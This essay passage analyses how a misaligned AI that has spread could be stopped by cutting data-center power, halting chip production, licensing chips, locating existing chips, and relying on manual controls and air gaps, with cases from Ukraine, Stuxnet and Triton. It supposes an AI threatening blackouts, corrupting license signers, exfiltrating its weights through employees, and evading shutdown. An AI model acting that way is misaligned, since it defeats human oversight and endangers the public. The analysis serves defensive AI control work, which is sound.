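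Texas has gone further with Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, which requires new sites that draw 75 MW or more to have equipment that lets the grid operator cut their supply when a severe shortage forces it to shed load. In an emergency, the operator can also direct some large sites to reduce their demand or switch to backup generation. The industry resisted the bill. At a hearing, Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, whose members include Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Google, warned of "significant consequences" from even a "momentary interruption", The Spokesman-Review reported. He said the customers at risk included governments, law enforcement, hospitals and banks.

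The Texas law shows that a legislature can require large data centers to install a remote disconnect switch before they open. As a defense against a misaligned AI, however, the law has gaps. It allows power to be cut during an electricity shortage, but not because a tenant is dangerous. The 30 MW building falls below its size threshold, as do many of the places where an AI could quietly run. The sites it does cover can keep running on their own generators. A state could fix the first problem by amending the law to cover dangerous tenants, which would cost much less than installing the switches from scratch.

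Colgan and colleagues criticize current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop an AI and neglecting how to carry out the decision. Kill-switch bills don't fill that gap, because the version DW describes would have companies disable or throttle technical processes and involves no physical switch.

### What sudden disconnection does to the grid

A grid has to match generation to consumption from second to second. When a very large customer suddenly stops drawing power, power plants briefly produce too much, and voltage and frequency rise. If they rise far enough, protective devices disconnect other equipment to prevent damage. If those devices also disconnect power plants, the surplus can turn into a shortage.

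Data centers in Northern Virginia, where they are exceptionally concentrated, have dropped off the grid in large numbers at least twice. In July 2024, a fault on a transmission line caused a series of brief voltage dips, and data centers drawing about 1,500 MW automatically switched to backup power. A larger loss followed on July 22, 2026. Early reports put it at about 3,100 MW, and Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, wrote that it took only seconds. Howland (2026), in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*, gives a later figure of 3,800 MW, the largest such loss in the history of PJM, the organization that runs the grid in much of the eastern United States. According to Marcellus Drilling News' *PJM* (2026), a routine fault triggered the loss even though the transmission system had cleared it correctly.

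Lights flickered in homes from Washington to Chicago, 404 Media reported. According to PJM (2026), its operators and those of Dominion, the local utility, had to respond quickly to spikes in voltage and frequency, and they stabilized the grid.

These incidents are the best available evidence on whether cutting the grid connection stops a data center, and they suggest that it doesn't. Thousands of megawatts of computing hardware lost grid power without warning and apparently kept working. PJM says the data centers that disconnected in July switched to their own backup generation. Nobody was trying to shut the sites down or block their fuel, so the incidents don't show how long they would have lasted if someone had been.

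The risk to the grid depends on how much load officials cut at once. The 30 MW building is less than 1 percent of the load lost in July, and its utility could disconnect it without much trouble. Cutting off every data center in northern Virginia in the same second would be dangerous, so officials would have to do it in stages. Dropping 3,800 MW in eight steps, with ten minutes between them for power plants to reduce their output, would take 70 minutes. The delay hardly matters because the backup generators will run for two days anyway, but the first step would warn an AI in the buildings cut off later.

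Regulators are now trying to make data centers stay connected through small disturbances, which engineers call riding through a fault. PJM and NERC, the body that writes reliability standards for the North American grid, sent separate proposals to federal regulators in November 2026 (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). The rules needn't interfere with a deliberate shutdown, because a site that can ride through a voltage dip still loses power when someone opens the breaker. But a misaligned AI with access to the power controls of many data centers could still disconnect them all at once, and could use the threat of a blackout to discourage anyone from acting against it.

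### Data centers with their own power plants

Diesel generators eventually run out of fuel, but a growing number of data centers are getting permanent power plants of their own, mostly because the grid can't supply them soon enough. By July 2026, companies had announced about 10.6 gigawatts of on-site generation at 12 projects, nearly three times the load that left PJM's grid that month. At Colossus, xAI built a power plant with as many as 35 gas turbines.

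A data center that runs on its own gas turbines doesn't need the substation, and if the gas arrives by pipeline, it doesn't need fuel trucks either, so the chokepoint becomes the valve on the pipeline. A single gas line may be easier to close than a road is to guard, and turbines without a large store of fuel stop soon after the gas does. But the pipeline belongs to a different company under different regulators, and officials would have to work out their authority over it from the beginning. Some sites also have a grid connection and a tank of diesel in addition to the turbines, so a crew would have to cut off all three.

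Policies for ordinary power shortages could make it harder to shut data centers down by cutting their electricity. PJM wanted to cut off new data centers of 50 MW or more first when electricity ran short, unless they brought their own generation, according to Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first*. That is a reasonable way to protect households, but it also rewards companies for making their data centers independent of the grid. In October 2026 federal regulators rejected a plan to make data centers bear more of the burden in shortages (Kyrylenko, 2026, *Federal Regulators Block Data-center Power Restrictions as Grid Faces Blackout Emergency*). The decision removed one incentive to build on-site power, but the long wait for a grid connection is still a strong one.

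The government may also not want to cut the power. When xAI faced a lawsuit over gas turbines at one of its data centers, the Department of Justice intervened on its side. The Defense Department called the site critical to national security and revealed that Grok had helped fire thousands of missiles in the Iran war, according to DiGangi (2026), in *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit*. If a model at such a site misbehaved, the officials with the most power to stop it would also be among the customers who depend on it most.

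All of this favors a disconnect inside the building, between the servers and every source that feeds them, whether grid power, diesel or gas. It could cut off one tenant's racks without cutting off the rest. However, it works only if someone at the site is willing to use it.

### An AI spread around the world

Cutting the power to an AI requires knowing where it is running. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, 2025), considers an AI that has already spread around the world, can survive without human maintenance and is about to cause a catastrophe. Vermeer looks for measures that the United States could take alone and at short notice, and examines releasing AI tools to hunt the AI down, setting off a nuclear electromagnetic pulse and shutting down the global internet.

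A nuclear weapon detonated high above the ground produces a pulse that induces large voltages in wires and antennas. The standard figure for the pulse's peak field strength is 50,000 volts per meter. At that strength, a one-centimeter antenna picks up 500 volts, which can permanently damage small electronics. A detonation at an altitude below 100 kilometers can affect more than a million square kilometers, but the field exceeds three-quarters of its peak only in an area of about 100,000 square kilometers directly below the explosion. Vermeer therefore estimates that it would take 50 to 100 detonations to cover the contiguous United States with a field that strong. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The explosions would also have to be spaced out, because the atmosphere takes an unknown amount of time to recover after each one.

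Vermeer argues that the plan would be viable only under four assumptions:

1. The pulse does enough damage to the electronics the AI depends on.
2. The United States has enough suitable weapons and the means to deliver them.
3. The attack hurts the AI's plans more than it hurts people's ability to survive and respond.
4. Other nuclear powers don't mistake it for a first strike and retaliate.

The first assumption is doubtful. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the field about tenfold, so the 500 volts in the antenna would fall to 50, and large computing facilities may have this kind of shielding. Nobody can find out how much damage a real attack would do without carrying one out. Vermeer considers it extremely unlikely that all four assumptions would hold, especially for a global attack. When defenders know where the AI is, cutting power to a cluster of data centers or a whole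 region would probably be better.

An electromagnetic pulse could damage power lines more than the computers inside data centers. If so, it would cut off grid power, as opening the breakers would, but at much greater expense. Data centers would switch to their generators, as they did in Virginia, while hospitals and water plants used up their own diesel. Data centers with undamaged gas turbines might have power for longer than almost anyone else.

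Shutting down the internet has the more modest aim of stopping copies of the AI from spreading and working together. One way is through the border gateway protocol, which about 200,000 separate networks use to share routes for traffic. If all the largest backbone companies withdrew their routes at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. Vermeer assumes that the US government could take control of almost all of these companies, most of which are probably foreign, and stop the routing quickly, and that the AI couldn't build fast routes of its own through smaller or private networks. A capable AI might build such routes easily. Automatic monitoring systems might also restore the withdrawn routes.

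Shutting down the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, would be harder than it looks and might not stop the AI. Twelve organizations run the system's 13 root servers, nine based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If all the servers stopped, most lookups would probably fail after about a day, once the copies of their records stored around the network had expired. But the government would have to take control of all twelve organizations at the same time, and nearly 2,000 duplicates of the root servers exist worldwide. Even then, the AI might not need names, because software can store the numerical addresses and use them directly.

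The last approach is to disconnect cables by hand. The world has more than 1,500 active exchange points, where networks hand traffic to one another, and more than 600 undersea cables built or planned. Vermeer judges a complete disconnection physically impossible in any useful time. It would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and nearly unanimous agreement among governments. Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchange points and some important groups of cables might disrupt most internet traffic, but satellites and private links would still work. By one estimate, 50 to 70 percent of all internet traffic in 2016 passed through data centers in Loudoun County, Virginia. The events of July 2026 suggest that a blackout there would not take those data centers offline, so someone would have to disconnect the cables on site.

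All three methods would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every machine it had reached, and they would have to organize the work without the internet. Meanwhile, they would lose many of the services that depend on it, including payments, traffic control and public safety systems. The shutdown might do less harm to an AI that had prepared for it than to people.

Vermeer concludes that governments should plan together before a crisis, so that many countries can act locally instead of one country acting everywhere. That is sensible, but if the AI has spread, nearly all of the local power cuts have to work. Suppose it runs at 200 sites, and officials have a 99 percent chance of shutting down each one in time. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that every shutdown succeeds is only about 13 percent. Raising the figure for each site to 99.9 percent still leaves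 an 18 percent chance that at least one copy survives. How quickly a surviving copy could spread again would depend on how many chips it could find to run on.

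## Limiting chips and the right to run them

An AI copy that survives a wave of power cuts needs chips to spread onto, and new chips come from a slow supply chain with very few suppliers. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from a research group that tracks AI hardware, describes the main suppliers. TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. It depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which etch features smaller than a virus onto silicon. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes these machines, and a single machine weighs 165 tons. Three companies supply most of the fast memory that AI chips need, and a shortage of it was perhaps the tightest limit on chip production in late 2025.

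Faster thinking does little to speed up chip production. TSMC announced its first factory in Arizona in 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. An AI might design a better chip in an afternoon, but it would have to wait for the same factories as everyone else. The main alternative is Huawei, which uses a separate manufacturing chain and accounted for about 6 percent of AI chips in 2025. Unless the AI can build and run its own factories, governments could cut off most of its future chip supply by instructing a handful of companies.

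### What a halt in production would change

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia chip that was most common in 2023 and 2024. Companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If chips take three months to go from sale to operation, about 16 million of these were running. The stock tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026, which would bring the totals to about 60 million sold and 48 million running by the end of the year. Epoch AI has also found that the computing power sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, which suggests about 53 million sold instead.

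Suppose a misaligned AI wants to run a million copies of itself around the clock, which would match the working hours of about 4.2 million full-time employees. The hardware it needs depends on the model and the chip. NVIDIA reports a benchmark of AI agents running on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large but fairly efficient Chinese model. Each of its GB300 chips ran 57.5 agents at once and each older H200 ran 1.4, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. The benchmark set a speed of 20 or 60 tokens (word fragments) per second for each agent, so faster copies would each need more chips.

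Running a copy of one of today's most capable models takes roughly 11 to 57 times as much hardware as running a copy of DeepSeek V4 Pro, judging by estimates in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026). Li and Bye estimate that the AI chips produced from 2025 through 2027 could match the hours of 8 billion full-time workers if they ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, but only 140 to 700 million if they ran the most capable models.

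| One million copies | Chips needed | Share of the 48 million H100-equivalents running |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on GB300s | 17,400 | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on H200s | 714,000 | 1.5% |
| A top model on GB300s | 200,000 to 1 million | 1% to 5% |

The shares count a GB300 as 2.5 H100-equivalents and an H200 as one. For comparison, OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). About half of OpenAI's computing that year went to inference for around a billion users. A misaligned AI could match that inference capacity with less than 2 percent of the chips now running.

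If every factory stopped making AI chips today, these numbers would hardly change for months.

| H100-equivalents running | Production continues | Production halts today |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 48 million | 48 million |
| After one month | 53 million | 53 million |
| After two years | 432 million | 60 million |

The halt makes no difference after one month, because the chips that data centers switch on that month left the factory before it began. After two years, an AI that held 4 percent of the running chips throughout would have 2.4 million H100-equivalents instead of 17 million. It would also miss out on better chips. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold.

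Better software would offset some of this. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years at that rate, 60 million chips could train a model that would take 540 million today, even with every chip factory closed. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, uses a mathematical model of AI that speeds up AI research. He finds that physical limits can cap the capability developers can deploy, while each improvement still leads to the next.

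Over several years, halting chip production can keep an AI from growing, but it can't stop one that is already running. Governments would have to order the halt long before the emergency, when it would be hardest to justify.

### Chips that stop without permission

Licensed chips could act much faster. Such a chip works only while someone keeps renewing its permission to run.

The license is a short digital message with an expiry date. The issuer, which could be the manufacturer, a government agency or an international body, signs it with a secret key. A security module on the chip holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. When the chip starts, and at intervals afterward, the module checks that the signature is genuine and that the license hasn't expired. The module needs its own clock, or a counter of the operations the chip has performed, because otherwise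 an AI could set the date back. When the license expires, the module shuts the chip down or slows it to a small fraction of its normal speed.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed an early version of the idea. Security modules would check a chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, and in some cases an operating license. The report focused mainly on export controls. It noted that many chips on the market already had much of the necessary technology, although that technology would need hardening against determined attackers. Progress since then has been slow. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, focused on verifying the location of exported chips. That August, Nvidia publicly rejected kill switches in its chips. In November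 2025, Scher and colleagues still described remote technical checks on chips as being in their early stages.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a worldwide version in the essay *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025). Industrial AI hardware, but not consumer hardware, would need new signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one with no military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the signers couldn't keep one country's chips running while stopping another's. Buterin wanted people to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment, to gain time to prepare.

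With weekly licenses, the chips stop within seven days unless the signers renew them, whereas a power cut works only if officials act before the AI copies itself elsewhere. If the signers are deadlocked or can't tell which reports to believe, they can withhold their signatures without knowing where the AI is. Copying itself to another building doesn't help the AI if the chips there need the same signatures.

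However, the advantage depends on people making a real decision each week. If a server renews the licenses automatically, the chips keep running unless someone intervenes, and people again have to act faster than the AI. Officials who have approved renewals for 200 weeks in a row will probably approve the next one without much thought. Refusing would also be drastic, since it would stop hospitals' and banks' AI systems along with the dangerous one. Separate licenses for each data center would make refusal easier, but officials would again have to work out where the AI was running.

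Even a successful pause might leave an AI enough chips to run on. Cutting today's AI computing capacity by 99 percent would leave the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s. A million copies of a top model wouldn't fit, since they need at least 500,000, but a million copies of a model as efficient as DeepSeek V4 Pro would need only 9 percent of the remaining capacity if the surviving chips were GB300s. After a 90 percent cut, a million copies of the top model could fit too.

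Requiring more signatures makes it harder for the AI to keep the chips running, but it also makes accidental stops more likely. Suppose each of three signers has a 1 percent chance of failing to sign in any given week because of a technical fault or a political dispute. If the chips need all three signatures, they have a 79 percent chance of stopping by accident at least once a year. If any two signatures are enough, that chance falls to about 1.5 percent, but the AI then has to deceive or corrupt only two signers. If it has a 10 percent chance of succeeding with each, independently, its chance of keeping the chips running rises from 0.1 percent to 2.8 percent. Licenses that stay valid for an extra week or two would prevent many accidental stops, but would also give the AI that much more time.

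### Finding the chips that already exist

Licensing new chips would not restrict old ones. If every chip sold from 2027 onward needed a license and the stock kept tripling each year, 89 percent of the world's chips would be licensed by the end of 2028. But the older chips, equivalent to 60 million H100s, would still work without permission, so letting every license lapse would leave the world with about as much computing power as it has today.

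Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute similarly argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the total. Their draft agreement, from November 2025, is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs of more than 10^22. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations, so an unmonitored cluster of legal size would be of little use for a large training run.

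The agreement requires members to locate existing chips for two further reasons. The United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding some, so voluntary registration wouldn't reassure either. Inspectors also need to know where the chips are to enforce technical checks, because an owner they can't find could decline to install the firmware that adds those checks. Governments would look for chips using sales records, mandatory reports, electricity consumption, intelligence work, surprise inspections and tips from whistleblowers. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips.

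Most of the stock shouldn't be hard to find. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of it at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. But if the five companies' share has held, other owners now have about 17 million H100-equivalents, several times what a million copies of a top model would need.

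Smuggled chips would be the hardest to trace. In its overview, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth went through Malaysia. If the median is right and the chips were all H200s, they could run more than 900,000 copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The chips entered China despite US export controls, which suggests that a misaligned AI with money and human helpers could get chips the same way.

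The draft is also a much better defense against an AI that nobody has trained yet than against one that has already escaped. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it focuses on training, and that governments would need more invasive controls on inference if a model were dangerous just to run. The draft would let anyone keep sixteen H200s without monitoring, enough to run about 22 copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro. An AI would need some 45,000 such clusters to run a million copies, but a few dozen copies in three rented offices could still do a lot of harm.

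More efficient algorithms would steadily weaken the limit. If algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, after two and a half years a single H100 could do the training that 16 can do now. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they think it would be wrong to monitor those even if it were possible. They therefore want governments to restrict research on more capable AI as well as chips, and estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to that research.

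That gives the enforcers a great deal of power. Centralized hardware, monitored training and lists of researchers would be useful to an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues reply that the current path is worse, because one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. They suggest shared international control, narrow legal authority and transparency as safeguards. Their comparison will persuade people who expect superintelligence soon, but it does little to reassure those who doubt that and would still have to live under the controls. Licensed chips raise the same concern, since any signer whose consent is essential could threaten to stop the world's AI hardware to get its way. Buterin's identical signatures prevent the signers from singling out one country, but the signers could still threaten everyone.

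Owners may also tamper with the chips. An AI could unlock every chip of a given type at once if it stole the signing key or if the security module had a flaw that software could exploit. A well-made module would force the attacker to open the hardware and alter it by hand. If that took an hour per chip, 100 technicians could unlock the 17,400 GB300s in about a month of working days, but the 714,000 H200s would take them more than three years. An AI without a body would have to recruit those technicians and get them into the building.

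## Physical access and manual control of machinery

The need for people on site protects other machinery as well as chips. An AI that has taken over a power company's computers can operate every breaker those computers control, but it needs a person on site to move a breaker that works only by a hand lever. Running more copies of itself doesn't remove that need.

### Levers, wires and keys

A hand-operated switch is the simplest way to keep software from controlling a machine. Many large breakers have a selector switch on the cabinet with two positions, remote and local. When it is set to local, commands from the control room have no effect.

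A hardwired interlock blocks a dangerous action with wiring or moving parts instead of a program. In 2024, hackers linked to Russia made a tank overflow at a Texas water plant, according to *Securing America's Energy Infrastructure* (Tudor, 2025), testimony to Congress from Idaho National Laboratory. A float switch wired into a pump's power supply can prevent that kind of overflow. When the water lifts the float, the switch cuts power to the pump, even if the control software is signaling it to run.

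A one-way data link, or data diode, has a transmitter on the machine's side, a receiver on the other and no path back. Engineers at headquarters can see a turbine's temperature, but neither they nor an AI that has taken over headquarters can send the turbine a command. However, ordinary software often expects a reply to each message. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its international partners (2026) warn that a badly installed diode can disrupt a plant by interrupting these exchanges.

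The same guidance explains how to disconnect a plant's control network completely. The network must be physically separate, sharing no switches, routers or computers with other networks, and staff must be able to keep the plant running after unplugging it. Dividing shared equipment through software settings gives only minimal protection, because an intruder could change the settings. In the guidance's example, a fictional power company disconnects in five stages. It first blocks employees working from home, then remote access from inside its own buildings, then all links to the office network, then less important links to other control networks, and finally everything else.

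The last safeguard is a key. Some industrial controllers accept new instructions only while someone has turned a physical key to the programming position.

| Safeguard | What an attacker needs someone to do | Rough time at the site |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-operated switch | Reach each switch and turn it | Under a minute per switch |
| Hardwired interlock | Open the cabinet and alter the wiring | Minutes to an hour per machine |
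| One-way data link | Connect a second path that carries data inward | Minutes to an hour |
| Disconnected network | Carry in an infected device or reconnect a cable | Minutes, after perhaps weeks of waiting for a carrier |
| Key held by staff | Steal the key, force the lock or win over the holder | Minutes to days |

These times are illustrative and leave out travel and breaking in. They are short, so none of these safeguards would hold for long at a single unguarded site, but the safeguards give much more protection when the attacker has to act at many sites. Suppose an AI wants to open breakers at 30 substations and has one human accomplice. If each substation takes an hour, including the drive, the job takes 30 hours, and the power company will notice the first outage almost immediately. If software can open the breakers, the AI can cut off all 30 substations within minutes.

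### The 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid

On the afternoon of December 23, 2015, hackers attacked three regional power companies in Ukraine within 30 minutes of one another, disconnecting at least 27 substations and cutting power to about 225,000 customers. It was the first publicly acknowledged cyberattack to cause a power outage. The fullest account is *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing center, and SANS, a security training institute.

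The attackers had been inside the companies' networks for more than six months. They got in by emailing infected Office documents to employees, then stole passwords and used the companies' own remote connections to reach the control systems. On the day of the attack, they locked the operators out of their workstations and opened the breakers with the ordinary controls.

The hackers also tried to slow the recovery. They corrupted the devices that relay commands to the substations, so that even a repaired control room couldn't close the breakers remotely. They wiped computers, and at one company they flooded the call center with thousands of calls. At one or more companies, they reprogrammed a backup power supply so that the company's own buildings would lose electricity too.

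Crews still went to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. The companies switched to manual operation and restored power within several hours. One company reported that its substations were disconnected for three hours. The hackers probably lost their means of opening those breakers again when they destroyed the relay devices.

More than two months after power returned, the sites were still running "under constrained operations", according to NDTV's *Sophisticated Attackers Hacked Ukrainian Electric Grid*. The corrupted relay devices were beyond repair, so the companies couldn't control those substations remotely again until they had replaced them.

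The three Ukrainian power companies recovered from the attack because people could still close the breakers by hand. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2019), a report on a US bill, notes that Ukraine relied on manual technology more than most American utilities and that the attack could have been worse. But the companies had also automated their grids enough for someone to open the breakers remotely, which made them attractive targets, according to E-ISAC and SANS.

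The attack also shows why an interlock isn't enough. An interlock such as a float switch can stop a pump but can't make it run, so when the harm is an outage, the defender needs people who can run the machinery manually, without its computers.

A fast AI would shorten the preparation for an attack far more than the recovery from it. Tudor says attacks on industrial control systems usually take months or years to prepare. Much of that time goes into studying an unfamiliar system and writing and testing software for it, which an AI might do in days. Defenders would then have much less time to notice the intruder. But the crews would still need only a few hours to close the breakers if the attack were no larger.

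### What became of analog backups in the United States

The Ukrainian attack inspired a group of US senators, including Angus King and Jim Risch, to propose isolating the grid's most critical controls with "retro" technology. The sponsors argued that analog devices would force even the most sophisticated hackers to touch the equipment, according to Daily Energy Insider's *Senate approves bill seeking low-tech solutions to thwart grid hackers*. They introduced the first version of the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act in June 2016. It became law three and a half years later as part of the annual defense bill, which the House passed by 377 votes to 48, SecurityWeek reported.

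The law set up a two-year pilot program at the national laboratories for companies that volunteered, authorized only $11.5 million in total and gave no agency any new power to regulate. The Department of Energy's *CESER's Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force* (2022) lists the main results. Working with 35 organizations, the task force described 20 new categories of vulnerability, drew up model network designs and compiled a searchable table of more than 75 standards. It also wrote a national strategy for cyber-informed engineering, which means designing physical systems so that a cyberattack can do less damage. These documents are useful, but the original proposal was to install equipment, and the list includes no analog or manual backup installed at a utility.

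Idaho National Laboratory has done more of the practical work, using a method called consequence-driven engineering that began in 2016 with $300,000 (Oberhaus, 2025, *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering*). The researchers had concluded that nobody could fix every vulnerability, so the method assumes that a skilled attacker will get in. Engineers first choose the functions that must not fail and trace everything they depend on. They then work out how an attacker would cause the most harm, and remove or disrupt the digital routes to it. At one natural gas company, the team narrowed thousands of miles of pipeline to a handful of compressor stations and digital devices that needed better protection.

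The laboratory tested the method with the utility Florida Power and Light. Since 2018 the program has received more than $40 million in federal money, worked with utilities and military sites more than 35 times, and licensed the method to 11 companies. Tudor testified in December 2025 that it was still active. But 35 is a small number for a country with more than 170,000 water and wastewater facilities alone, by Tudor's count.

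Peterson (2021), an industrial security specialist, makes a more basic criticism in *Consequence and INL's CCE*. Peterson was disappointed that the method isn't mainly about reducing consequences, even though its promoters say a skilled attacker will gain control whatever the defenders do. Reducing consequences matters a great deal against a misaligned AI, because removing a remote connection protects a pump only until someone restores the connection or the AI finds another, while a float switch still works after the AI has taken over the network.

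Federal policy is still voluntary. In May 2026 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, announced CI Fortify, which asks operators of essential services to prepare for a crisis in which phones, internet and suppliers are unreliable and attackers may already be inside their control networks. It also asks operators to rehearse a switch to manual operation in case isolation fails, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*. The initiative is not binding, according to Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026). The need for such preparation is growing. Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, described a wave of cyberattacks on utilities in summer 2026.

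### Safeguards that don't depend on outthinking the AI

Vermeer and Heitzenrater borrow a method from security engineers to turn physical limits into safeguards. Security engineers combine basic building blocks into procedures that people can follow, and they state exactly what they assume the attacker can do.

In one illustration, Alice sends a message to Bob while an AI called AIvan tries to read it. AIvan can search computers for stored keys, so Alice and Bob keep their keys offline. They put their equipment inside metal shielding, which blocks radio signals, and switch to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Finally, in case AIvan invents new physics, they use a one-time pad.

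A one-time pad is a string of random bits as long as the message, and Alice and Bob each have a copy. Alice combines each bit of the message *m* with the matching bit of the key *k*, and Bob reverses the step:

*c* = *m* ⊕ *k*, and *m* = *c* ⊕ *k*,

where ⊕ gives 0 if two bits match and 1 if they differ. For every possible message of that length, some key would have produced the same *c*, and all keys are equally likely. AIvan therefore learns nothing from *c* except its length. Most other encryption relies on problems that nobody has found a fast way to solve, and a more intelligent AI might find one. With a properly used one-time pad, there is nothing to find.

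The difficulty is that someone has to deliver the key to Bob in advance, and Alice can never reuse any part of it. This is still practical for controlling machinery. A valve that receives one 100-byte command every minute uses about 53 megabytes of key a year, so a cheap memory card could hold enough for decades.

A one-time pad doesn't protect a message from changes. If AIvan knows a command is OPEN, it can alter the encrypted bits so that they decode as SHUT. Alice can prevent this by adding a check code made with more secret random bits. The pad also gives no protection if AIvan controls the computer on which Alice types the command.

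The transfer limit described earlier, which caps a link's bandwidth, is another physical safeguard. One terabyte is 8 × 10^12 bits, so the copying time is

- at 1 megabit per second: 8,000,000 seconds, or about 93 days
- at 1 gigabit per second: 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

If defenders detect such a transfer at the earlier example's rate of 0.2 per day, the AI has a 98 percent chance of finishing unnoticed over the fast link and roughly a one in a hundred million chance over the slow one. The second figure is too optimistic to trust, because a slow transfer is easier to mistake for normal traffic. If the detection rate falls to 0.01 per day, the AI has a 40 percent chance of finishing the slow transfer unnoticed, though defenders still have three months to look for it.

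### Stuxnet and the crossed gap

Otto Barten, who would like the RAND approach to succeed, raised the objection mentioned earlier that human attackers have already beaten many of these safeguards. The best-known case is Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010 that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. The plant's control network was not connected to the internet, and investigators generally believe that Stuxnet got in on a portable drive.

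Stuxnet proves that malicious software can reach machinery on a disconnected network. But the disconnection made the attack much harder. The attackers had to prepare for a long time, find a way to get the software carried inside, and write it to work largely without further instructions. A misaligned AI could probably write better software, and faster, but it would still have to wait for someone to carry it in, and it would have the same trouble correcting a mistake once the software was inside.

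Disconnecting a plant can create new ways for the AI to get in. The Australian guidance warns that staff at an isolated site have to bring in data on removable drives, and that the machines used to check those drives may stop receiving updates. Every software update that someone carries in therefore gives the AI another chance to enter the plant's systems.

Barten objects to bandwidth limits because an attacker may need very little bandwidth. This is plainly right for sabotage, since a 100-byte command crosses even the slow link in less than a thousandth of a second. A limit low enough to keep a large AI in a building would still let a short command into a power plant. To block such commands, operators need a one-way link or no link at all.

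Barten also argues that an AI could get around shielding and encryption by manipulating people. An employee could copy a terabyte onto a portable drive in about half an hour, at 500 megabytes per second, and carry it out of a shielded room. Vermeer and Heitzenrater answer that persuasion is uncertain and can expose the attacker, especially when several people have to cooperate. Shielding at least forces the AI to find a willing employee, and a guard can search that employee at the door.

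The RAND researchers go too far if they expect existing safeguards to be sufficient. But Barten's objection is much weaker when defenders use a safeguard only to gain time. Protecting existing machines does nothing against an AI that invents a new weapon, and that objection is harder to answer. Defenders would have to stop the weapon at the laboratory or the factory.

### How manual control disappears

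Some interlocks that look like hardware are computers. Tudor lists the Triton attack on a Saudi petrochemical plant among the most notable of the past decade. It targeted the plant's safety controllers, which shut down equipment when a reading such as pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. The controllers were programmable, and the attackers got into them. A key switch on the controllers was supposed to prevent reprogramming, but someone had left it in the programming position. To find out whether software can affect an interlock, an inspector should trace the wiring from the sensor to the motor and check whether it passes through anything that accepts updates.

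Companies also give up manual control to save money. Suppose a water company has 200 pumping stations and each needs a two-hour visit every week, including the drive. The visits take 400 hours a week, which is full-time work for ten people. With remote control, two people might do the same job from a desk. The company saves eight salaries but loses staff who know the equipment first-hand, including which valves stick. Tudor notes that industrial control systems often stay in service for 30 to 40 years, so the people who last ran a plant by hand may have retired long before its equipment is replaced.

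A cheaper compromise is to let engineers monitor the stations over one-way links and give up remote control only where a wrong command could do serious harm. The company would still need people near those stations. Physical isolation also isn't feasible everywhere. Widely scattered sites may have to use a phone company's network, and for these the Australian guidance recommends strong encryption on separate devices.

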